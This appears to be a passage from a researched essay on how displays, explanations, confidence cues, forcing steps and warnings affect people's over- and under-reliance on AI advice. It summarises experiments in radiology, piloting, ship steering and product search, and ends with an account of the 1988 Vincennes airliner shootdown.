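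The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers and found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, and were wrong less often when they said "enemy" than when they said "friend". This caution remained with every display for figures that appeared 50 metres away, but disappeared with the bar or the dots for figures at 75 metres. Their estimated error rate when they said "enemy" was 18% with the plain box and 33% with the dots, although the uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap.

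Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the system more when the target was hard to see. But the simulation made the system's estimates less accurate and more uncertain at long range, so soldiers seem to have relied on them most when they were worst. They could have waited for the figure to come closer, but a points system encouraged them to decide quickly, and they took about three seconds on average. A half-filled bar is a useful cue to wait only if the operator has time.

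### Doubtful passages in generated text

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so their text gives readers few signs of uncertainty. Designers can add such signs by colouring passages in which the system has low confidence. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this with people researching and comparing products. People who used a search tool based on a language model worked faster than those who used a traditional search engine, but they relied too much on the model when it was wrong. In a second experiment, people who also saw coloured highlighting on information that might be incorrect spotted more of the errors and made more accurate decisions, with little change in most other measures.

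Highlighting suits this task because shoppers can easily look up a doubtful figure, such as a car's boot space. But a manager may have no practical way to check a highlighted sentence in a summary of 200 interviews.

The result also depends on what the colour represents. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a designer could colour the improbable ones, but these probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. In a sentence about a treaty, a model may split the probability between "signed" and "concluded", although both are correct, and then assign a high probability to the wrong year because many of its training texts contain the same mistake. The display would highlight the verb and leave the wrong year unmarked.

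Highlighting some passages may make errors in the rest harder to notice. Radiologists missed more cancers when software had failed to mark them, and readers could likewise assume that somebody has checked the plain text. A good test would compare how many errors readers find in the unhighlighted passages with how many other readers find in the same passages when nothing in the text is highlighted.

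### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence information helped people adjust their trust in the model, but it improves accuracy only if people have relevant knowledge the model lacks. An operator without such knowledge can see that the advice is doubtful but has nothing better to replace it with.

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 201 people identified plants and animals in photographs with the help of a ranked list of labels from an image-recognition model. About half also saw the probability of each label as a percentage and a coloured bar.

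| | Model's first choice | People with the list | People with the list and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 58% | 46% | 53% |
| Animals | 62% | 59% | 63% |
| All images | 59% | 52% | 57% |

Showing people the probabilities made them more accurate overall, but they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's first label. Part of the gain may therefore have come from copying the model more often. Participants said they knew more about animals than plants, and they matched the model's accuracy only on animals. Their 1-point lead on animals is too small to prove that they combined their own knowledge with the model's predictions. The model was also an early one, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems.

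Workload could also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms helped in experiments where people had a second task, while the students in their own study had only one task. This fits the earlier parcel example, in which two levels of flag helped most when the operator was short of time.

The benefit also depends on how much work a check takes. Suppose a system marks half its outputs "90%" and half "60%", both figures are accurate, and the operator can always find the truth by checking. If a wrong decision is as bad as the work of five checks, an operator who knows only the average of 75% should check everything, which means 100 checks per 100 outputs. With the confidence figures, the operator can check only the 50 outputs marked "60%". About 5 of the others will be wrong, which is as bad as 25 more checks, so the total falls from the equivalent of 100 checks to 75.

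If a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as a check, the operator should check even the outputs marked "90%", and the figures don't reduce the amount of checking. If a wrong decision costs only twice as much as a check, no output is worth checking. So the same labels, equally well calibrated, can help in one job and make no difference in another.

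## Recommendations, explanations and the evidence behind them

How much work it takes to check advice depends partly on whether the advice states the problem or only the action to take. A pilot can compare the message "ice on the tailplane" with how the aircraft is handling, but a pilot told to "reduce flap" first has to work out what problem the system has diagnosed.

A status display describes the situation ("Ice on the tailplane"), while a command display gives an instruction ("Reduce flap"). With a status display, the pilot has to choose the action, which takes time and may go wrong. A command display saves that step, but the pilot also loses a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit. This can be dangerous with ice, because the right action for a wing stall can make a tailplane stall worse, and vice versa. The usual recovery from a wing stall is to push the nose down, while a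 tailplane stall generally requires the pilot to pull back and reduce flap.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two formats in a study of 27 pilots. Nine had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches and ran into ice. The researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

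Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar, because pilots who don't know a condition well have little knowledge to check the display against.

Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition may be too strict, because a command display could still be better overall if its errors were rare enough. Suppose a command display adds 10 points to a pilot's score when it is right and subtracts 40 when it is wrong, while a status display adds 8 and subtracts 16. The status display is better than no aid if it is right more than 67% of the time. The command display has to be right more than 80% of the time to be better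 than no aid, and more than 92% to be better than an equally accurate status display. The real break-even points depend on the true gains and losses, which nine pilots per group are too few to estimate precisely.

A status display can also mislead, because the status is often an inference. The aid in this experiment was a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as measuring how ice affects the aircraft's performance and control, using the whole aircraft as the ice sensor. "Ice on the tailplane" is therefore inferred from how the aircraft flies, much as "valve closed" was inferred from a signal at Three Mile Island.

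### Showing the constraints of the task

Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed a more ambitious approach to status displays, which they called ecological interface design. The designer first works out what constrains the process, from its purpose and its balances of mass and energy down to individual pumps and valves. The display shows these constraints as shapes, so the operator can see when something violates them. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to be able to cope with faults that no designer had foreseen, for which no alarm or stored advice would exist.

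For example, a pump might put 10 litres of water per second into a tank while a drain lets out 10. The display could draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. When the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the water level should stay the same. If the line is vertical but the level is falling, water is escaping somewhere else. If an AI system then advises the operator to speed up the pump, the operator can see that this would restore the level without stopping the leak.

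A single answer, such as "speed up the pump", gives the operator nothing to compare it with. A ranked list is a little better because it shows the other options the system evaluated. But if the list scores "speed up the pump" at 0.6 and "look for a leak" at 0.3, the operator still can't tell which fact about the tank would reverse the order.

Ecological displays work only where somebody knows the constraints. A conservation law governs the flow of water, but no comparable law connects the pixels of an X-ray to pneumonia, or an aircraft's track to its pilot's intentions. These displays also depend on accurate sensors. If the drain's flow meter reads 10 when the true flow is 12, the operator will look for a leak that doesn't exist.

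### What an explanation has to do

Where designers can't show the constraints, they often add an explanation of the advice instead, such as a highlighted part of an image, a few sentences of reasons or a list of the factors the model used. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which explanations improved people's performance, others in which they had no effect and others in which people accepted wrong advice more often.

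One account of the disagreement is that an explanation helps only when checking it takes less effort than solving the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed a similar cost-benefit framework, in which people decide whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but anyone can quickly check whether a highlighted route runs through a wall.

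Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to solve a case alone. The AI is wrong in one case out of five, and each wrong answer takes 30 minutes to put right. Accepting every answer takes 6 minutes per case on average, which is faster than solving every case alone, so the analyst should accept everything. Now suppose an explanation lets the analyst spot every error in 2 minutes. The analyst spends 2 minutes checking each case and another 10 solving the one in five that fails the check. This averages 4 minutes per case, so checking is now faster than accepting everything.

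If the explanation exposes only half of the errors, the average goes back up to 6 minutes and the analyst gains nothing by reading it. So the explanation must be quick to read and also look different when the advice is wrong.

### Pictures, reasons and ratings

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. When an explanation highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two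 drops was not statistically significant.

The clinicians had to judge whether the highlighted area was a good reason for the diagnosis, which requires much of the same skill and effort as reading the X-ray. They may also not have expected a model to be biased in this way. The time needed to look at a highlighted X-ray can't explain this result, because it takes only seconds.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six forms of support for people choosing meals to manage diabetes, and assigned 18 people to each. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one form of support. The forms included text explanations, visual explanations that highlighted and labelled parts of the picture, and confidence levels.

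The paper's counts show how people reacted to the suggestions.

| | AI right (1,674 decisions) | AI wrong (486 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 5% changed to a wrong answer | 46% changed to a wrong answer |
| First answer was wrong | 42% changed to the right answer | 7% changed to the right answer |

People were about as likely to switch from a right answer to wrong advice as from a wrong answer to right advice. Their overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, but accepting every suggestion would have raised it to about 78%, the AI's own accuracy.

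People spoiled 94 of the 203 right answers that the AI contradicted, and corrected 200 of the 481 wrong answers for which the AI had the right one. If they had accepted every AI answer, they would have spoiled all 203 right answers but corrected all 481 wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that text explanations and confidence levels improved accuracy, while visual explanations did not. They attribute the improvement to visual explanations in one passage of the results, but to text explanations in the abstract and discussion. People who saw the visual explanations rated the system as more reliable afterwards (6.0 on average, up from 5.3), so these explanations seem to have improved people's opinion of the system more than their decisions.

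Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the meal again, because people had already answered the same question twice before the support appeared, and no group had a third attempt without it. With 18 people per group, a significant gain in one group but not in another is also weak evidence that the two forms of support differ.

One participant said the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none, which fits the argument about the effort of checking. Anyone can check for pizza at a glance, and another participant said this mistake made them want to choose the other plate. But a correct list of foods would not have settled which meal was better for blood sugar, so this quick check can catch errors in what the AI recognised but not in how it compared the meals.

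Kokje and colleagues studied a simpler addition, a similarity rating. People decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. The rating was 1 minus the model's measure of the distance between the faces, so a distance of 0.75 appeared as 25% similarity. Across three experiments, the first with 80 people, the ratings helped no more overall than a plain "match" or "mismatch", although their effect on reliance depended on whether people had to ask for them.

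The similarity rating comes from the same calculation as the advice, so a model that mistakes two brothers for one man will also rate them as similar. The rating may help people spot close cases, as a confidence score does, but they still have to do the whole task of comparing the faces themselves.

### Explaining the rules beforehand

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship to avoid another one. An aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to respond. The aid's advice on turns was right 87.5% of the time. The researchers explained its criteria once, before the task began.

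The aid gave each direction of turn three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for passing too close to the other ship, straying from the course and breaking the collision rules, which favoured turning right and passing behind. It added the penalties and recommended the direction with the lower total. For example, if a left turn scores 0.2, 0.1 and 1, and a right turn scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the totals are 1.3 and 1.6, so the aid recommends turning left even though this breaks the rules. A student who doesn't know that the aid has taken the rules into account may think the recommendation is a mistake.

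The students knew the three criteria but not the calculation. Pharmer and colleagues compared them with students in an earlier study, where the aid ignored the collision rules. Acceptance of correct advice to turn left was 61%, compared with 48% in the earlier study, and acceptance of wrong advice was 68%, compared with 85%.

These comparisons are shaky because the researchers did not assign students to the two studies at random, and the aid's algorithm had changed along with the instructions. Elsewhere, the paper gives the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 63%, possibly for a different set of trials. Compared with that figure, acceptance did not increase.

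In the new experiment, students accepted 72% of correct advice on turns and 68% of wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. This is understandable, because the explanation contained nothing about the particular ships on the screen. If the explanation helped, it did so by removing a bad reason for rejecting good advice, without requiring students to check anything. That would be an exception to the claim that explanations help only when they make checking easy. In a second experiment with 56 students, showing confidence scores beside the advice made no significant difference to acceptance.

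A designer could go further and show the three penalties for both turns, or draw both predicted paths with the closest distance between the ships. Students could then see why the aid recommended one turn, and overrule it if they thought safety should count for more. They still could not detect an error in the ships' measured positions, because both the paths and the advice would be calculated from those positions.

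### A flat map or an augmented-reality overlay

Changing the display can also change how hard it is to check a recommendation that comes with no explanation. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people in a real two-storey building to choose the quickest of four imaginary coffee machines within 20 seconds. Walking took one second per metre, and each person in the queue added 15 seconds. A machine 30 metres away with three people waiting therefore took 75 seconds, while one 60 metres away with no queue took 60.

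All participants wore a headset and used two displays, a flat map of each floor and an "X-ray" overlay that showed the machines and their queues in their actual positions, as if the walls were transparent. For half of the decisions, a simulated AI suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were for the best machine, two were for a mediocre one and one was for the worst. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best machine, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 0 for the worst.

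| | Flat map | X-ray overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Cases of overreliance per eight decisions | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Cases of underreliance per eight decisions | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Average time with AI | 12.1 s | 13.0 s |
| Median rate of errors in pointing to the chosen machine | 8% | 0% |

The overlay made it harder for people to choose a machine, though it helped them point to the one they had chosen. Liu and colleagues had expected it to help because people would not need to translate a map into the space around them. But a machine behind a wall looked close even if the walk to it was long, and the figures in a queue hid one another. With the map, 22 of the 32 people usually made their own choice first and then consulted the AI, whereas many started from the AI's suggestion when they used the overlay.

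People accepted about a quarter of the flawed suggestions with the map and nearly half with the overlay, which supports the idea that people accept more wrong advice when checking is harder. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as mainly overreliance, because people using the overlay accepted more flawed suggestions than they would have by choosing at random. But underreliance also roughly doubled, and random choice is a poor standard for people who are trying to use advice. The simpler reading is that the overlay made people worse at judging the machines, so they made more mistakes of both kinds.

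Following the AI more often would have helped people when they used the overlay. Its suggestions scored 0.75 on average, while people scored 0.66 alone and 0.70 with its help. With the map, people scored 0.88 alone and had little to gain from the AI. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was, so they could not have worked out when following it would help.

An ecological display for this task would show each machine as a bar divided into walking time and waiting time. Operators could then check the AI's suggestion at a glance, but they could find the shortest bar just as quickly and would not need the AI. In tasks like this one, where checking an answer takes nearly the same work as finding it, a clearer display of the facts may be more useful than advice with an explanation.

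### A conversation or a dashboard

Language models let operators ask for an answer instead of looking for it on a screen. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters. They assigned 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to one or the other, both with the same simulated factory data. The managers did three tasks of increasing complexity, the easiest being to find the day with the lowest consumption.

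| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot only on the easy task. They were also more accurate with it on that task, but the difference was significant in only some of the paper's analyses. On the other two tasks, the differences in accuracy and time were too small to be reliable. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but this advantage shrank after the first task.

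Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes information easier to get, while a dashboard keeps several facts in view for comparison. Chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. This explanation is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could also have helped the dashboard group catch up. The analysis also leaves out 100 of the 234 managers who entered the main study, mostly because they withdrew, failed checks or broke the rules. If more struggling managers withdrew when using one interface than the other, the comparison would favour that interface. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better on the hard task.

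The experiment measured how willing managers said they were to rely on each system, not whether they accepted wrong advice. They were about as willing to act on the chatbot's output alone as on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another tool.

To measure overreliance, researchers could plant the same error in both interfaces. The chatbot might name Tuesday as the day with the lowest consumption when it was really Thursday, and the dashboard might highlight Tuesday even though its chart showed a shorter bar for Thursday. A third group could use a chatbot that displayed the chart with its answer. If fewer people accepted the wrong day with this chatbot than with the text-only one, the difficulty of checking would explain at least part of the overreliance on text-only answers.

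## When advice appears and how easily it can be accepted

A chatbot answers only when a manager asks, but a dashboard can highlight Tuesday's bar before the manager has looked at the chart. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one considers and adjust it too little. Suppose an analyst would estimate a 20% chance that a parcel is dangerous, a model's estimate is 80%, and the analyst always moves a third of the way from the first figure to the second. The analyst would end at 60% after seeing the model's figure first, but at 40% after making an estimate first. Judging first anchors the analyst to their own estimate instead, which helps only if that estimate is better than the model's.

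Advice can greatly change even experts' judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results do not show whether the radiologists would have resisted wrong suggestions better if they had recorded their own ratings first.

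### Advice at once, later or on request

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing AI advice before and after an initial judgement in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red triangle marking any finding at 60% or higher. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's output and could revise.

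| | Advice at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree.

The triangle itself seems to have influenced what radiologists reported. Those who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings with AI confidence just below the 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who made their own judgement first reported 25% and 40%.

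Radiologists who judged first were protected from wrong advice mainly because they took little notice of any advice. They changed their answer on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. In the table, showing advice at once raised accuracy by two points where the AI was right and lowered it by four where it was wrong. At those rates, it gives better overall accuracy than judging first unless the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. But the differences are small for a study of 19 people, and overall accuracy is a weak measure here. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

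A larger trial also gives little support to having users make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher, which was significant. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, and physicians without it 75%, so most of its influence improved their answers.

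Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI may have anchored on the physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering these answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A second opinion that builds on the first is less likely to expose mistakes in the first. A designer can prevent this by sending the model only the case and storing its opinion until the physician has answered.

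People who record a judgement before seeing AI advice can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then received the AI's decision and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

Another option is to show advice only when the operator asks for it. This avoids interrupting operators who are sure of their answer, but advice would help most when they are sure and wrong, and then they have no reason to ask for it.

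### Defaults and the work of refusing

When an answer field starts with a value, an operator who does nothing accepts that value. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, every likelihood slider started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the recorded estimates were 0%. Many of these probably reflected the radiologists' judgement, because most findings were absent. But the researchers could not tell whether a radiologist had judged the likelihood to be 0% or had ignored the slider, so they left the 0% estimates out of part of their analysis. Empty fields would have solved the problem, but would have required at least one action for each of the 1,320 findings that each radiologist judged.

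If the software fills in the AI's answer, leaving the field unchanged counts as agreement. The child-welfare software in Allegheny County does something similar when it preselects an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues add that staff there need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child at high risk.

Requiring operators to give a reason only when they refuse advice makes refusing more work than accepting. Suppose accepting takes one click, while refusing requires a written reason that takes two minutes. There are two possible answers, and choosing the wrong one adds ten minutes of work later. If q is the probability that the advice is wrong, accepting takes an average of 10q minutes and refusing takes 2 + 10(1 − q). Refusing takes less time on average only when q is above 0.6, so an operator who thinks the advice is 55% likely to be wrong can still expect to save time by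 accepting it. Requiring a reason for both choices would bring the threshold back to 0.5, but would add two minutes to every acceptance.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a reason only when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would limit the extra work, and writing the reason might reveal that it is weak. But it would also make it hardest to reject the AI's advice when the AI is most confident, including when it is wrong. A designer worried about such errors should also ask for a reason for some acceptances.

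Adding an "unsure" button may not help much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they became more confident. Paying them for accuracy partly reversed this, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but were less inclined to.

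### Consent and veto

When a system can act as well as advise, the designer has to decide what happens if the operator does not respond. A system that requires consent does nothing until the operator agrees, while one that allows a veto goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are right, and the operator misses one prompt in 20 because of other work. That is about 50 missed prompts, 45 for right actions and 5 for wrong ones. These misses block 45 needed actions under consent and let 5 wrong ones through under veto. If the operator handles the other prompts equally well in both cases, consent is better only when taking a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as missing a needed one. That may well be true of firing a missile, but it is unlikely to be true of stopping a drug pump that is giving an overdose, where a missed prompt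 under consent lets the overdose continue.

However, the operator may not handle the other prompts equally well. Under veto, an operator can stop reading prompts without any immediate consequence. Consent requires at least a click, which leaves a record even if the operator clicked without thinking. Under veto, the log looks the same whether the operator agreed, hesitated too long or had left the room.

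### Making operators think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Medicine used such steps before AI systems did, such as checklists that made doctors rule out another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps for AI advice. One showed the advice only after a click, one asked for the person's own answer first, and one made people wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

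The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For comparison, some participants worked without AI, and others saw its advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure.

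| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people who used the AI did much worse than people who had no AI on the questions where its advice was wrong.

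Overall performance did not improve, apparently because forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad, as judging first did in the X-ray study. If a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, the table implies that people chose the right ingredient on roughly 72% of the other questions when they saw the advice at once, and on 67% with forcing. A gain of 19 points on the questions with wrong advice and a loss of 5 points on the rest, which were three times as many, nearly cancel out. Forcing would be useful where accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

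Buçinca and colleagues found that people did best on the questions with wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. In the direct comparison, however, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but not as significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use. People may also have trusted the AI less because they caught its mistakes.

People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. Correct full decisions rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, but only the first rise was significant. Buçinca and colleagues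 warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but their evidence is thin because both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier measure.

### Newer tests of forcing

Later experiments show that the choice of step matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered what-if questions about changing a key step in the plan, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Answering both sets seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if questions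 more helpful.

This extends the case for forcing beyond the multiple-choice tasks that, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), most earlier studies used. Other results are less favourable. In the meal experiment by Chen and colleagues, reflective questions prompted people to think about the AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow wrong ones. Asking people to rate their own confidence, which gives them nothing new to examine, changed little. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more successful study on predicting diabetes, in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. A question probably helps most when it directs people to something they can check, as the questions about a plan's assumptions did.

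### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less of the operator's time than an extra step, because the operator reads it only once. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on all ten that had one particular mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

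| | Errors on the mix with wrong advice | Errors on that mix after the AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

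In the first experiment, the group told "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from the group told "80% correct". The evidence that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy is therefore suggestive at most.

In the second experiment, some participants got a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and they made significantly fewer errors than those who got no warning. The third experiment repeated this and added a group that never had advice. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and both assisted groups made about eight times as many errors on these samples as the unassisted group. Once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted group, so Vicente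 and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the bias people carried over. But the two assisted groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this conclusion is also uncertain.

In the third experiment, over 80% of people in both assisted groups said they had noticed the AI making errors. Those who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the AI on samples it got wrong, so ignorance of its mistakes can't explain these results. Most disclaimers contain only general information about the AI's errors. A developer who knows where the system fails could write a more specific one, such as "This system often mislabels samples with slightly more dark cells", so that operators know where to look.

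The task was also easy enough to do without the AI, so participants lost little by ignoring it. When the AI's advice is better than the operator's own judgement, a warning could lead the operator to reject it, and these experiments were poorly suited to detecting that effect.

### Time pressure and habit

Extra steps take time that an operator may not have. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 parcels adds more than eight hours of work. Recording a judgement first can add much less time. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in the average time per image, and physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took about a minute longer per case, a difference that was not significant. Even so, the radiologists who judged first thought the AI did less to speed up their work.

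Early advice may be the better choice under time pressure. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking when time was short, but could harm it when they had enough time. People in a hurry may not have formed a useful judgement that early advice could displace. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people tend to accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more than they can process. An added step can make this worse by using up attention the operator needed for checking.

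Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the decision. If the mailroom imposed the 30-second wait only on the 50 parcels with the lowest model confidence, it would add 25 minutes instead of eight hours. But selecting parcels this way will miss errors where the model's confidence is high, so the software should also pick some parcels at random.

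A more serious objection is that operators will learn to perform the steps without thinking, much as they learn to dismiss frequent alerts. A clerk who must record a judgement to reveal the advice can click "harmless" every time, read the advice and then change the answer, which in practice means seeing the advice first. An operator made to wait 30 seconds can ignore the case until the wait ends. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on it, which is too short to show whether such habits develop.

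*Who Thinks First?* compares people who must engage with the task to unlock the AI with people who wait a similar time regardless of what they do. This comparison can separate the effect of thinking from the effect of delay. To detect a habit of relying on the AI, an organisation would also need records from months of use. If operators' first answers become less accurate while their final answers increasingly match the AI's, they have probably stopped making their own judgements.

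## Displays in air defence and military targeting

Air-defence crews may have only a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew, but it was not an AI system and did not tell the crew to fire. It recorded its data second by second, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew had believed.

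Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the seven minutes after takeoff from the data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ship's captain first heard of a possible air threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

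### How the airliner became an F-14

Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. Throughout the flight, the airliner answered with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Only military aircraft use Mode II.

The design of the supervisor's equipment probably contributed to this error. He selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but his separate transponder readout kept querying the area round the airport because he had to move the query area by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have sent the Mode II reply, and the weather that day could have carried the signal unusually far, but nobody confirmed its source.

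The main system, which matched transponder replies to individual aircraft, never held a Mode II code for the airliner, but a crew member labelled it "F-14" on the large screen that the captain and his senior officers shared. The label did not show that it depended on one brief reply on a separate device. People made this guess, but a model's guess causes the same problem when it is drawn as an ordinary hostile symbol.

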